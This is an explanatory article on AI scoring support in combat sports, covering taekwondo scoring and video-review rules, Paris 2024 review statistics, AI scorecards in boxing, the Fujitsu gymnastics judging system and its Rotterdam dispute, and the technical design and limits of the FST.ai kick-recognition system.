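# AI support for referees in combat sports: accuracy, explanations and who has the final say

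## How combat sports are scored and why calls are contested

AI support for referees in combat sports is software that analyses camera footage and sensor data from a bout, recognises what the athletes did, and suggests a score or a ruling to the officials. These officials are the centre referee beside the two athletes, the judges at the corners or at ringside, and in some sports a jury that watches replays. Developers have built or proposed such software for taekwondo, boxing and fencing, among other sports. Taekwondo is a good place to start because its scoring is already largely electronic and its officials already use video to settle disputes.

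### Who awards the points in taekwondo

A taekwondo match is the best of three rounds, and at the Olympics each round lasts two minutes. Both athletes wear a protector and scoring system (PSS), body and head gear with sensors that register hits. World Taekwondo, the sport's governing body, changed the scoring in January 2026 and again in June, so descriptions from 2025 are partly out of date. The values below follow World Taekwondo's *Amendment Proposal to the WT Competition Rules and Interpretations* for January, with the June change to penalties added.

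| Action | Points | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Punch to the trunk | 1 | Sensors for the force, where the athletes wear sensing gloves; a judge for the technique |
| Kick to the trunk | 2 | Trunk sensors |
| Turning kick to the trunk | 4 | Trunk sensors for the hit, a judge for the turn |
| Kick to the head | 3 | Head sensors |
| Turning kick to the head | 6 (5 until the end of 2025) | Head sensors for the hit, a judge for the turn |
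| Penalty against the opponent | 1, or 2 for passive fouls in the last ten seconds of a round | Centre referee |

In taekwondo, a turning kick is a kick delivered out of a spin. The sensors in the protector and scoring system (PSS) can detect whether a foot landed hard enough, but not whether the athlete spun first. A judge awards the extra points for the spin on a manual scoring device, and those points do not count if the PSS did not register the kick.

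Punches are now scored in a similar way. In bouts with sensing gloves, when the PSS detects a punch of sufficient strength, the judge's box vibrates and the judge has one second to confirm that the technique was correct (USA Taekwondo, 2026). A judge who responds too late can still stand up and award the point, but no judge can award a point for a good punch that the PSS missed.

A bout needs fewer judges now that punch scoring is partly automated. Older systems used two or three corner judges, and at least two had to agree before a point counted. Where the gloves, trunk and head all carry sensors, one "technical judge" is now enough. A single person may therefore decide whether a head kick earns three points or six, a three-point difference that was two points a year earlier.

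A penalty (*gam-jeom*) gives the opponent a point, and an athlete who gets five in one round loses the round. Athletes get them for falling down, stepping over the boundary line, grabbing, or attacking after the referee calls *kal-yeo*, the command to break. Under World Taekwondo's *Amendment Proposal to the WT Competition Rules and Interpretations* for June, falling, crossing the line or running away in the last ten seconds of a round gives the opponent two points. The amendment also makes it a foul for any part of the foot to cross the line. Carriere (2026) explains in *Application of the WT Rules*, a guide for Canadian officials, that the old wording left room for inconsistent calls and for athletes to exploit them.

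A lead of 15 points normally ends a round early. If a round ends in a tie, the tie-breakers in Carriere's list are, in order, points from turning kicks, higher-value techniques, points from penalties, and hits that the sensors registered. The officials vote on who was superior only if all of these are equal, and they consider things like aggressive match management and sportsmanship.

### How a coach challenges a call

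Instant video replay (IVR) lets a coach challenge a call and have a review jury check the video. The coach has five seconds from the action to stand up, raise a blue or red card and call the referee. The centre referee asks for the reason and passes the request to the review jury, which must not share a nationality with the contestants. The jury watches the replay and signals "accept" or "reject". If it accepts the whole request, the coach gets the card back; otherwise the coach loses it. The ruling is final, apart from a narrow right of appeal over scoring arithmetic at the biggest events.

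Coaches can challenge only certain calls, which Carriere lists as misidentified punches, the extra points for a turn, penalties against their own athlete, and penalties that the referee failed to give the opponent. They can challenge a missed penalty only for four fouls: crossing the line, falling down, attacking after *kal-yeo* and attacking a fallen opponent. Since June, coaches have had to use a separate technical card for complaints about the sensors, the clock or the scoreboard, and a coach whose complaint is wrong gives the opponent a penalty point.

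Until January 2026, taekwondo coaches could request a video review of any head kick that had not scored, and they did so more often than they made all other types of review request combined. Now, if the head gear has sensors, only the centre referee can request this review, and only after stopping the match to give the struck athlete a count. To start a count, the referee must have seen a strong impact, staggering, bleeding, an eye injury or a knockdown. World Taekwondo says it made the change because coaches should not be able to request replays on matters left to the electronic scoring system (PSS).

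Officials can start some reviews themselves. If the judge seems to have missed a turn, the centre referee can call a meeting with the judge, or the review jury can suggest one, and the judge then asks for the replay. The June rules also allow the jury at top-grade events to refer a possible passive foul in the last ten seconds to the technical delegate or the competition's supervisory board if the footage is unclear.

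### Boxing rounds and fencing lights

Boxing judges use none of this equipment. Three judges in professional bouts, and five at the Olympics, sit at ringside and score each round independently under the 10-point must system, in which the winner of a round must get ten points and the loser gets nine or fewer. An ordinary round is 10–9, while a knockdown or a very one-sided round usually makes it 10–8. Professional judges consider clean punching, effective aggression, defence and "ring generalship" (control over where and how the fight happens), but no formula sets their relative weight. Each judge totals the rounds to determine a winner, and the majority decides the bout. Judges don't assign points to individual punches, and a boxer who barely wins a round gets the same 10–9 as one who wins it comfortably.

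In foil fencing, a machine registers touches and a referee decides which ones score. The foil has a spring-loaded tip, and each fencer wears a conductive jacket over the torso, which is the valid target. A touch on the jacket turns on a coloured light, and a touch anywhere else turns on a white one. After the first touch, the scoring box allows the other fencer roughly 300 milliseconds to land one too, so both coloured lights often come on together. The referee then rules on right of way, also known as priority. Roughly, the fencer who first extends the arm and threatens the target has right of way until the attack misses or the opponent parries. It then passes to the opponent's reply. When both touches are on target, only the fencer with right of way scores. If the referee cannot tell which attack came first, neither fencer scores.

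### Contact, technique and who did better

Most disputes in these sports are about one of three things: whether contact occurred, which technique it was, or who did better.

Questions of contact and technique have a physical answer. For example, enough well-placed cameras could show whether a foot touched the headgear. Footage can't settle a close boxing round in the same way. Two competent judges could agree about every punch and still give the round to different boxers because one cares more about aggression and the other about defence. Right of way in foil also relies more on judgement. Slow motion shows when each arm began to move, but referees have to interpret a convention to decide whether that movement was an attack.

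The division is not quite this clear. A head kick in taekwondo now needs "a proper level of impact". Force is a physical quantity, but a video frame does not measure it, and somebody has to choose the threshold. The vote on superiority and some penalties are purely matters of judgement. USA Taekwondo separates "objective" fouls, which referees must punish at once, from "subjective" ones such as grabbing, which they should punish only when the foul clearly affects the match. Its four examples of objective fouls are the same four that a coach may ask the replay jury to call against an opponent, so replay requests about an opponent's fouls are already limited to things that a video can show.

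Current software is built for the physical questions. Pose estimation locates the joints of each body in every video frame. Action recognition identifies the technique in a stretch of video or sensor data. A confidence score is the probability a model assigns to its output being correct, which may not match how often such outputs are correct. *AI-Enhanced Precision in Sport Taekwondo* (Shariatmadar and Osman, 2025) gives a worked example from the proposed system FST.ai, which finds 18 joints in a frame, follows them for half a second, and returns "turning head kick" with a confidence of 91.7%.

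A contested call is a ruling that a coach, an athlete or an official has challenged. A call is ambiguous if qualified officials still disagree about it after seeing all the available evidence. Many contested calls are not ambiguous. For example, the referee may have been standing on the wrong side, and the first replay angle settles the call.

### How often coaches challenged at Paris 2024, and how often they won

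The best data on contested calls in taekwondo come from the Paris Olympics. *Faster, more accurate?* (2025), a study that also had AI re-judge the clips, reports 255 video reviews in 158 matches, or about 1.6 per match. Of these, 210 (82%) concerned head contact. The boundary line was the next most common subject, with ten reviews, and six concerned the points for a spinning technique. The reviews succeeded 54.7% of the time. The study's totals are slightly inconsistent (139 successes and 115 failures make 254, and the categories sum to 242), but the gaps are too small to change the overall pattern.

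The success rate was above one half partly because the sensors and the jury applied different tests. The PSS required an impact. According to *Paris 2024 Olympic Games*, the briefing by Kim, the chair of World Taekwondo's referee committee, the jury checked a head-kick challenge only for contact by any part of the foot below the ankle bone, anywhere on the headgear, including the face and the strap. A toe that brushed the strap could therefore correctly go unregistered by the PSS and still earn three points on review.

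Failed challenges are also an imprecise measure, because a rejection did not always mean that the kick missed. If a coach claimed two head kicks and the video showed one, Kim instructed the jury to add the points for that kick but still reject the request. The jury would also reject a challenge over a kick that landed after the referee had already given a penalty. The 54.7% is therefore not an error rate.

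A second study of the same Games, *The impact of the instant video replay session on the contest process* (2025), in the *International Journal of Sports Science & Coaching*, analysed 156 contests and found a different figure, 44%, which has since been misquoted. A coach's challenge led to points that altered the outcome in 85 rounds, or 44.04% of the rounds that had a review. That implies about 193 rounds had at least one review.

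The two percentages therefore measure different things, and both can be correct. The 54.7% is the share of reviews in which the request succeeded, while the 44% is the share of rounds in which the points made a difference. Two successful challenges in one round count as two successes in the first figure but at most one altered round in the second. A successful challenge may also alter nothing if the athlete was going to win the round anyway. However, the trade outlet MasTKD, in *Taekwondo in Search of Trust*, reported the 44% as the share of reviewed rounds in which the referee's original decision "was overturned", and the 85 rounds as 85 reviews.

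MasTKD also blames the sensors, alleging that the PSS at Paris missed many legitimate hits and that organisers skipped equipment tests on the mat before each match to save time. It takes the rise in challenges with each 30 seconds of a round as a sign that coaches did not trust the equipment. The sensors may well have failed, but the timing of challenges is weak evidence for it. *The impact of video review in karate kumite* found the same rise across 555 matches in karate, where human judges award the points without sensors. A simpler guess is that late points matter more and that coaches have little reason to save a card when the match is nearly over. Reviews changed the result in 13.1% of the karate matches that had one, but this figure cannot be compared directly with taekwondo's 44% because it counts whole matches rather than rounds.

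Reviews also take time. The quickest at Paris took 47 seconds and the longest more than half an hour, while the athletes waited on the mat and were not allowed to sit or drink. Shariatmadar and Osman describe a head-kick review at the 2025 cadet world championships that took nearly 90 seconds, and estimate from it that each court loses three hours a day, assuming 40 matches with three requests each. That estimate looks high, since the same calculation at the Paris rate of 1.6 requests per match gives a little over an hour and a half.

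These figures all describe the old rules. Of the 242 Paris reviews that the study categorised, 32, or roughly one in eight, had nothing to do with head contact. In bouts with head sensors, coaches can now challenge little else, and the head kicks that reach the jury are those after which a referee saw somebody stagger, bleed, go down or at least take a heavy blow. Software that detects whether a foot touched a helmet would have suited the typical challenge of 2024 very well. In 2026 it suits bouts with conventional headgear, where coaches can still challenge head contact, but with sensor headgear a touch alone no longer earns the points.

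## Choosing the system's role: what has been tried in real competition

The same model for recognising head kicks could be used to caption a television broadcast or to add three points to the scoreboard. These uses differ in who acts on the output and who suffers if it is wrong, so an organiser has to choose the system's role before they can judge whether it is accurate enough.

### Five roles, from least to most power

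| Role | What happens to the output | Cost of a mistake that nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics for broadcasters | Viewers see it during the bout | A wrong number on television |
| Shadow mode | Organisers store it and later compare it with the officials' rulings | A misleading test result |
| Finding frames for a review | The review jury starts from the moments and angles that the software picked | The jury rules without seeing the frame that mattered |
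| Suggesting a ruling | An official sees a verdict and accepts or rejects it | A wrong ruling that an official has approved |
| Awarding points unless stopped | Points go on the scoreboard, and an official has to step in to remove them | A wrong score |

Producing statistics for broadcasters requires little more than a camera feed and viewers who tolerate occasional miscounts. The statistics could still do some harm, because ringside judges and people placing bets might see or hear them during the fight.

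In shadow mode, a system runs during real bouts but its output doesn't affect the result. The organiser needs to store the output for every action, including the ones nobody challenged, and needs a way to find out who was right when the software and the officials differed. The officials must not see the output, because they might start to follow it, and the software would then look accurate partly because it had influenced them.

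Finding frames for a review is a limited role for software, but it could save a lot of time. A review jury has to find the half-second in which the foot reached the headgear, and then the camera that shows it best. With synchronised cameras, software could go straight to those frames and leave the ruling to the jury. It should offer too many clips rather than too few, because an athlete may lose the match over a missing clip, whereas an extra one takes only a few seconds to watch. The jury also needs the full replay in case the software picked the wrong moment.

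Errors matter much more once the software suggests a ruling. The organiser needs to know how often it is wrong on contested calls in particular, and officials need enough time and confidence to disagree with it. The main risk is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. An official on the fortieth match of the day might easily do this.

If the software awards points unless somebody stops it, its mistakes stand by default. It also has to assess every action in a match, while a review tool is used only for the few that somebody questions. In a match with 200 kicks, software that was right about 99% of them would still get two wrong, and an official would have to notice both.

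Taekwondo's trunk sensors already award points automatically, while its sensing gloves only detect possible punches for a judge to confirm. A taekwondo federation would be taking a new step if it let a machine interpret a movement, for example by deciding whether an athlete turned before kicking.

### Boxing: live statistics and an unofficial scorecard

Boxing has tried the less powerful roles at two of its biggest fights. In May 2024, the British broadcaster TNT Sports used DeepStrike, a system from the startup Jabbr, during the first bout between Tyson Fury and Oleksandr Usyk. According to TNW's *Can AI cure the corruption and biases that plague boxing?* (2024), TNT Sports needed no extra equipment. It sent its camera feeds to the cloud and got statistics back during the fight. DeepStrike counts and classifies punches, estimates their impact and produces 50 metrics for each boxer. To train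 it, Jabbr's analysts assessed more than 250,000 punches in slow-motion footage.

Allan Svejstrup, Jabbr's founder, says its DeepStrike system is 98 to 99% accurate at detecting punches and 95 to 99% accurate at classifying them, depending on the footage and the fight. These are the company's own estimates, and an average over all punches probably overstates the system's accuracy on the difficult ones. Those are body shots at close range, where one boxer's body can hide the blow from the camera and the software may record a hit as a miss. Jabbr tries to solve this with several cameras. For television, the relevant comparison is with CompuBox, the established service, in which two people tap keys when they see punches, and DeepStrike could improve on that without being perfect.

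The judges gave Usyk a very narrow win, while DeepStrike's numbers suggested a wider one. Svejstrup told TNW that replacing judges was "not the plan", but Radio Rahim, a boxing broadcaster who advises Jabbr, wants broadcasters to use the data to expose bad judges. Broadcasting statistics can put pressure on officials even when the statistics have no official standing, because millions of viewers get a second opinion on the scorecards.

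Combat IQ, a British startup that films mixed martial arts with cameras around the cage, sells odds to betting companies as well as material for viewers. Its founder says the money is in betting and fan engagement. A supplier like this would have a conflict of interest if it also advised the officials, so a federation should probably ask about betting customers before it signs a contract.

Usyk and Fury met again in Riyadh on 21 December 2024, this time with an "AI judge" presented by the boxing magazine *The Ring*. The day before the fight, Arab News' *World's first artificial-intelligence boxing judge unveiled for Fury-Usyk fight* (2024) reported that Turki Alalshikh, chairman of Saudi Arabia's General Entertainment Authority, had called it an experiment that would not decide the fight. All three human judges scored the bout 116–112 to Usyk, and the AI judge scored it 118–112 to him.

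The AI judge's 118–112 score may be less one-sided than it looks beside a 116–112 card. DAZN's *Here's how the AI judge scored the Oleksandr Usyk-Tyson Fury rematch* lists four rounds for Fury, but a boxer who loses four of twelve rounds can score at most 116, so the list can't be quite right. The simplest way to reach 118–112 is eight rounds for Usyk, two for Fury and two even rounds at 10–10. The numbers fit if two of the four rounds on DAZN's list were really even. The AI judge would then have given Usyk eight rounds, as a 116–112 card normally does, and the whole difference between the scores would come from the two even rounds.

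The AI judge ran in shadow mode, meaning that it ran during a real bout but had no effect on the result. The bout was almost useless as a test of accuracy, because a coin flip would have had an even chance of picking the same winner, and an error rate can't be estimated from one fight in which the three human judges agreed on the total. A serious trial would fix the method in advance, cover hundreds of rounds, including many close ones, and compare the scores round by round.

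### Gymnastics: from settling disputes to everyday judging

Gymnastics is not a combat sport, but it has gone much further than any of this. It is also easier for software in several ways. Only one athlete performs at a time, so no opponent blocks the camera. The apparatus stays in one place, and judges compare what they see with a long written code. Problems that turn up in gymnastics are therefore likely to turn up in taekwondo too.

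A gymnast's score combines difficulty, which depends on the skills ("elements") the judges recognise, and execution, which depends on how well the gymnast performed them. The Judging Support System (JSS), which the Japanese company Fujitsu developed with the sport's federation, mainly concerns difficulty. According to World Gymnastics' *AI Description*, one part of the system uses deep learning to locate the gymnast's joints in camera images. A second part applies programmed rules from the sport's Code of Points to identify the element from those positions.

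World Gymnastics was called the International Gymnastics Federation (FIG) until recently. The table follows the history in World Gymnastics' *Judging Support System (JSS)*.

| Year | Competition | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | World Championships, Stuttgart | First official use, on four apparatus |
| 2020 | Friendship and Solidarity Competition, Tokyo | First test of automatic difficulty scores, for vault |
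| 2021 | World Championships, Kitakyushu | Balance beam, making five apparatus |
| 2022 | World Championships, Liverpool | Horizontal bar and uneven bars |
| 2023 | World Championships, Antwerp | All ten apparatus |
| 2025 | World Championships, Jakarta | Trial by supervisors on two apparatus |
| 2026 | World Championships, Rotterdam | Planned use by supervisors on all ten |

Up to 2023, the system mostly spread to more apparatus. In Antwerp, Fujitsu also replaced the earlier sensors with ordinary image analysis from cameras (Fujitsu, 2023). After that, the system began to reach more of the officials.

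World Gymnastics' *Element Recognition Criteria* gives the established uses as "blocked scores and inquiries". A blocked score is one that officials hold back for checking, and an inquiry is a team's formal question about a score. In both cases officials use the software only after somebody has raised a doubt, which is close to the position of a taekwondo review jury. Supervisors, however, oversee the judges at each apparatus during ordinary scoring, so a system on their screens can influence the scores of routines that nobody has questioned. In a 2025 letter, FIG's men's technical committee described the Jakarta expansion as support for the jury that sets difficulty scores.

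Going from two apparatus to ten in a year was a big step, even though the software had covered disputes on all ten since 2023. The federation was more cautious with a separate project called Real Time judging. FIG's *MAG NLT#02* (2025) announced a "shadow test" of it during the apparatus finals in Jakarta, as the committee wanted to finish testing before using it live in 2026.

### The dispute over Rotterdam

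The Rotterdam championships ran from 17 to 25 October 2026, and complaints about the JSS began almost at once. Rick McCharles, a career gymnastics coach who blogs about the sport, supports the Fujitsu project. During the qualification rounds, McCharles (2026) wrote in *Nate Salsman & Kensley Behel on Men's Rotterdam Worlds qualifications* that everyone was excited to see it finally in use but that it was "prone to mistakes and even hallucinations". "Hallucinations" is a loose term here, since the JSS doesn't use generative AI and can't make things up as a chatbot does. But it could misplace a joint and then return the wrong element with an angle that looks exact.

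A more specific complaint after the championships concerned body positions. A gymnast's body is straight in a layout and bent at the hips in a pike, and the difference can change which element the judges recognise and so how much it is worth. McCharles (2026), in *Worlds 2026 Rotterdam Fujitsu Judging Support System Webinar Summary*, wrote that people in Rotterdam had assumed the software was behind harsher rulings on these positions. Some elements lost value even though they had been accepted only weeks or months earlier, which he called "unethical and unfair". He added that the software cannot analyse curved lines of the body. That would make sense for a system built on joint positions, because a straight line from shoulder to hip leaves out the arch of the back.

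There is little evidence that the software caused the harsher rulings, and McCharles himself presented the link as an assumption. Judges may have been stricter because of new guidance, or because they knew that supervisors could check their rulings against measurements. The federation could learn a lot by running the JSS on routines from earlier in the season and counting how many elements would have lost value.

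I think the complaint would have some force even if every measurement in Rotterdam had been correct.

The federation argues that the system measures angles more accurately than the human eye and that no judge can be expected to match it on close calls, which may well be true. But gymnasts had trained for judges who let a slight bend at the hips pass. A more exact instrument makes the rule stricter in practice, even if its wording stays the same, and athletes shouldn't first discover this at a world championship.

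Taekwondo would face the same problem with turning kicks. Pose estimation would replace the judge's visual assessment with a measured angle, and someone would have to choose the cut-off. Athletes whose technique falls just short would lose points they used to get. A federation could soften this by publishing the cut-off early and introducing it at the start of a season.

World Gymnastics has done part of this work with its recognition criteria, which are meant to show judges and coaches how the federation identifies elements. The JSS also supplies data for refining those criteria, so the software helps shape the standard it later applies. This is a good reason for people outside the project to review the standard.

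The most prominent critic is Hardy Fink, a veteran of the sport who qualified as a men's judge at 21. According to McCharles (2026), in *A Cautionary Look at the Fujitsu Judging Support System*, Fink attended the championships and was concerned about how officials had used the JSS there. Fink then wrote a long list of concerns and possible improvements, which went to the federation's decision makers. In late November, Fink was still collecting feedback. Fink proposes ways to bring the system into line with the federation's goals and values, so the list is more a criticism of how the federation used the JSS than a call to scrap it.

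World Gymnastics' general position is that the JSS "does not replace judges and does not make official judging decisions". It published this before Rotterdam, so it is not a reply to Fink. But a system can have more power in practice than its official role suggests. Even if a supervisor has the formal power to ignore a measured angle, doing so is hard to defend to a team that has lost a medal.

### A president who wants no judges

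Morinari Watanabe, the federation's president, has a more ambitious goal: "Our dream is to have no judges, only computers and AI awarding scores." McCharles (2026) quoted the remark in *Watanabe* in early November, commenting that the president had openly said what usually goes unsaid. GovTech traces the project to a joke about robot judges that Watanabe made to a Fujitsu manager in 2015. By 2018 it had become a plan, and the joint announcement *FIG to implement Fujitsu's Judging Support System* gave the aim of automating judges' scores from 2020.

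Six years after that date, the JSS still has no official power to score. The delay is relevant to similar promises in combat sports, where the conditions for cameras are worse.

Some people in gymnastics don't want the plan to succeed. Kim Tanskanen, an elite coach from Finland, told GovTech that a little subjectivity is part of the fun of the sport. McCharles would have computers measure things like height, distance and angles while humans judge artistry. Combat sports have a similar division between physical questions and matters of judgement.

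Watanabe's remark may also make the present system harder to run. A support tool depends on officials to report its mistakes and overrule it when they should. They have less reason to help improve it if they expect it to replace them. A federation that introduces such a tool would do well to announce the most powerful role it is considering for the tool, and what evidence it would want before giving it that role.

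### Where taekwondo could start

Taekwondo's experiments with AI are at an earlier stage. The AI in *Faster, more accurate?* judged clips from the Paris Games after they had ended, so it could not affect a result. FST.ai, which is designed to suggest rulings, has had a trial at Fujairah in the United Arab Emirates.

The 2026 Asian Games in Aichi and Nagoya adopted virtual taekwondo as a medal event, but we can learn little from it about refereeing ordinary bouts. The athletes kick at the air and never strike each other, as Kwon (권, 2026) explained in *허공 발차기로 메달을 딴다고?* in the South Korean newspaper *Segye Ilbo*. Nobody therefore has to judge whether a kick landed, which is the hardest question for a referee in ordinary taekwondo.

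For ordinary taekwondo, the best first use of the software seems to be finding frames for the review jury. This could shorten reviews without changing who makes the ruling, and the jury would notice many of the software's mistakes while watching the clips. The organiser could also test suggested rulings in shadow mode at the same events, using the same cameras.

The shadow trial would have to cover more than challenged calls. Only six reviews in 158 matches at Paris concerned the points for a spinning technique. At that rate, an organiser would need more than 5,000 matches to collect 200 such cases. Coaches may challenge these calls more often now that a turn is worth more, but probably not often enough to provide the cases needed. It would be better to save clips of every turning kick, challenged or not, and have several experienced referees rule on them without seeing the software's output.

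## From video and sensors to a suggested score

In the published design of FST.ai, cameras record a head kick, pose estimation locates the joints, a neural network names the technique, a contact test checks whether the foot hit the head, and a scoring rule converts the results into points. Each step uses the output of the one before, so misplacing an ankle during pose estimation can make the suggested score wrong by three points.

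Shariatmadar and Osman described the first version. *FST.ai 2.0* (Shariatmadar, Osman and colleagues, 2025) changed parts of it and added results from the cadet championships in Fujairah. It is hard to tell what ran there, because the second paper calls it a simulation with a dataset but also reports live capture from two cameras on one court. Many of the numbers in both papers are worked examples and may not come from a real kick.

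### Finding the joints

The first version needs cameras that record more than 60 frames per second (fps), and the Fujairah set-up had two at 120 fps. Software first evens out the lighting and sharpens blurred limbs. The usual sharpening methods estimate how the image was smeared and reverse that. In a head kick, the foot may move at more than 10 metres per second while the head hardly moves, so one correction for the whole frame won't suit both.

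FST.ai then runs OpenPose or a similar pose estimator. For each frame, OpenPose makes maps of how likely each joint is to be at each point in the image, and maps of which way the limbs run. The limb directions help the program connect a knee to the same person's ankle when two people are in the picture. The program then outputs coordinates and a confidence for each joint. In Shariatmadar and Osman's example, the confidences are 0.98 for the hip, 0.94 for the knee and 0.91 for the ankle.

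A Kalman filter follows each joint from frame to frame. It predicts where the joint should be from its earlier movement, and then corrects the prediction with what the pose estimator found:

new position = predicted position + K × (observed position − predicted position)

In this simple form, K lies between 0 and 1. A low K keeps the estimate close to the prediction, which helps when an arm hides the ankle for a few frames. However, when a kick lands, the foot stops abruptly, while the prediction, based on earlier movement, still has it moving. A low K would therefore smooth out some of the sudden stop that the contact test relies on.

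High kicks are also difficult for the pose estimator. *OpenPose* (2018) lists unusual poses, hidden body parts and overlapping people among its main causes of failure. A head kick at close range can involve all three. When people overlap, the program tends to merge parts of different bodies and miss someone. Training on more rotated images seemed to help with unusual poses but reduced overall accuracy on one standard test by about 5%.

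An older program, *DeeperCut* (2016), also merged people who stood close together and sometimes confused left and right limbs. Pose estimators have improved since then, but a left-right swap would still badly distort the measured speed of a kick. If the kicking ankle is 1.2 metres from the standing ankle and their labels switch between one frame and the next, the software would calculate a foot speed of 72 m/s from 60 fps video. *Impact Force and Velocities for Kicking Strikes in Combat Sports* (Corcoran, Climstein and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 88 studies in which the fastest kick was 18.3 m/s, so a simple speed limit would catch this error.

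The common 18-point OpenPose skeleton ends at the ankle, so it leaves out the foot, which is the part that has to touch the headgear. FST.ai calculates speed from the ankle and puts a box around the foot, so the position of the toes is partly a guess unless the developers use a version of the skeleton with extra points on the foot.

### Naming the technique

The second version of FST.ai treats the moving skeleton as a graph, a set of points joined by lines. Each point is one joint in one frame. Lines connect neighbouring joints, such as the knee and ankle, and also link each joint to itself in the next frame. Half a second of video at 120 fps gives 60 frames, each with 18 joints and two coordinates per joint, or 2,160 numbers for one athlete.

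A graph network processes these numbers in layers. Shariatmadar and colleagues give this formula for one layer:

H⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = σ( Σₖ Aₖ H⁽ˡ⁾ Wₖ )

- H⁽ˡ⁾ is a table of numbers at layer l, with a row for each joint. In the first layer, the numbers are the joint's coordinates.
- Aₖ records which joints are connected. The index k runs over different kinds of connection, for example along the body and across time.
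- Wₖ contains the weights that the network adjusts during training.
- σ is a simple function applied to every number, for instance one that replaces negative values with zero.

In words, each joint gets a new set of numbers that mixes its own with those of its neighbours, and training determines the mix.

For example, suppose each joint has only one number, its speed, which is 4 m/s for the hip, 7 for the knee and 12 for the ankle. Suppose also that A averages each joint with its neighbours and that W is 1. After one layer, the ankle has the value (7 + 12) / 2 = 9.5 and the knee has (4 + 7 + 12) / 3 ≈ 7.7. After a second layer, the ankle has (7.7 + 9.5) / 2 = 8.6, which now depends partly on the hip. A real network has many numbers per joint. After several layers, the ankle's numbers reflect how the whole leg moved over a stretch of time, which distinguishes one kick from another.

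The last layer turns the result into probabilities for the possible techniques. In the paper's example these are 0.15, 0.80 and 0.05, so the software reports a "valid head kick" with 80% confidence.

The word "valid" is too strong at this stage. The graph's eighteen joints describe one athlete, so it doesn't include the opponent's head. The network can recognise the movement of a head kick, but it can only infer contact from the way the kicker's leg moves.

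Some other movements also look like kicks. In an example from Shariatmadar and Osman, the first version mistook a slide for a kick three times in 12 matches, and retraining on these cases reduced later false alarms by 27%. Since 27% of three is less than one, the percentage must come from a larger count or be illustrative.

### Testing for contact

The first version reports a hit if two things happen together: the foot slows down sharply, and a box drawn around the foot overlaps a box drawn around the head. In the main worked example, the foot slows from 4.1 to 0.6 m/s in 0.033 seconds:

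(4.1 − 0.6) / 0.033 ≈ 106 m/s²

This has to exceed a threshold, but the description of the test doesn't include its value. The overlap between the two boxes must be above 30%. The software measures it as intersection over union, which is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. In the example the overlap is 36%, so the software reports a hit.

This test can fail because a video frame is flat. If the foot passes between the camera and the opponent's face, the boxes overlap even though nothing touched. The foot's apparent size is little help in detecting this error. If the head is five metres from the camera, a foot 30 cm in front of it looks only about 6% larger than it would at the head.

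A slowing foot doesn't rule out a miss either. Vagner, Cleather and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Dynamic Forces and Kinematic Indicators*, cite evidence that muscles at the back of the thigh work against the kick when there is no target, perhaps to protect the knee. If an athlete's muscles took a tenth of a second to stop a foot moving at 12 m/s, the deceleration would be 120 m/s², more than in the worked example. A foot that swings towards the camera also seems to slow down, because it crosses less of the image in each frame.

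Blocked kicks are probably an even more common source of error. When a kick lands on a forearm held in front of the face, the foot stops and the boxes overlap, but the foot doesn't touch the head.

The overlap rule can also reject good kicks. Suppose the foot's box measures 26 by 10 cm and the headgear's box 25 by 30 cm. About 90% of the foot's box would have to lie inside the headgear's box to reach the 30% threshold. This happens when the foot is in front of or behind the head from the camera's position, which is the worst angle for judging contact. From the best angle, where the foot is seen meeting the side of the headgear, the boxes only touch at the edges and the overlap is close to zero. Different box sizes would change the numbers, but a toe on the chin strap, which could score on review in Paris, would almost certainly fall below the threshold.

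A better test would use at least two synchronised cameras, roughly at right angles, to work out positions in three dimensions. The software could then measure the distance between the foot and the headgear instead of comparing boxes. FST.ai had two cameras in Fujairah, although the second paper's worked example still uses two coordinates per joint. *FERA* (2025), a foil fencing system, can't use this method because it works from single-view broadcast footage.

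### What the camera misses between frames

Even a perfect contact test can only use the moments the cameras recorded. The distance a foot travels between two frames is its speed divided by the frame rate.

| Frame rate | Foot at 12 m/s | Foot at 16 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 25 fps | 48 cm | 64 cm |
| 60 fps | 20 cm | 27 cm |
| 120 fps | 10 cm | 13 cm |
| 240 fps | 5 cm | 7 cm |

The lower speed is typical of a good roundhouse kick. *Comparison of Lower Limb Segments Kinematics in a Taekwondo Kick* (Estevan, Falco and colleagues, 2015) reports an average peak of 11.9 m/s for ten experienced athletes kicking a target at chest height. The higher speed is a hard case, near the top of the 6.9 to 18.3 m/s range that Corcoran and colleagues found for roundhouse kicks. Kicks to the head tend to be slower than kicks to the trunk, probably because they need more precision.

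If the headgear is about 25 cm wide, a foot moving at 16 m/s crosses in front of it in roughly 16 milliseconds. A 25 fps camera has only about a 40% chance of recording a frame in that time. A 60 fps camera will usually record one frame, and a 120 fps camera about two. A solid hit is easier to record because the foot stops, but a light graze barely slows the foot and may fall between frames.

The foot speed in the worked example of the contact test, 4.1 m/s, seems low, since it is below every peak speed in Corcoran and colleagues' review. The foot may already have been slowing down, or the numbers may be invented for illustration. The example also uses an interval of 0.033 seconds, which is the gap between frames at 30 fps, although the paper specifies cameras above 60 fps.

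The right deceleration threshold depends on the frame rate. If the foot loses the same 3.5 m/s between two consecutive frames, the calculation gives about 105 m/s² at 30 fps, 210 at 60 fps and 420 at 120 fps. An organiser who installs faster cameras has to raise the threshold, or the software will start reporting hits that it used to reject.

Motion blur depends on how long the camera exposes each frame, so a high frame rate alone doesn't remove it. A foot moving at 16 m/s smears across 13 cm during an exposure of 1/120 of a second, but less than 2 cm during 1/1000 of a second. Short exposures need bright lights. The cameras also have to be synchronized, since two 120 fps cameras that are half a frame apart would record that foot at positions nearly 7 cm apart.

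Faster cameras also produce more frames to process. Shariatmadar and Osman's example allows 9 milliseconds for pose estimation, 43 for naming the technique and 8 for the contact test. If the 9 milliseconds are for a single frame, the software would fall behind at 120 fps, where a new frame arrives every 8.3 milliseconds. This would matter for scoring every kick live but not for a replay, since half a second of video from one camera would take just over half a second to process. The second version ran on a powerful graphics card, and the paper gives a total delay of under 300 milliseconds.

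In the laboratory, Estevan and colleagues used eight cameras at 240 fps and attached 24 reflective markers to each athlete, who kicked a stationary pad with nobody else in the way. A tournament system has to measure the same movement with fewer cameras, no markers and an opponent trying to dodge.

### Three points or six

Once the software reports contact, the technique determines the score. The first version of FST.ai suggests three points for an ordinary head kick and five for a turning kick. The value for a turning kick should now be six, which is easy to change.

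The amount an athlete must turn is less clear. Shariatmadar and Osman's general description requires the torso to rotate by more than 90 degrees, but one of their examples uses 120 and another uses 150. A kick with 130 degrees of rotation would earn six points under the 90- and 120-degree cut-offs but three under the 150-degree cut-off.

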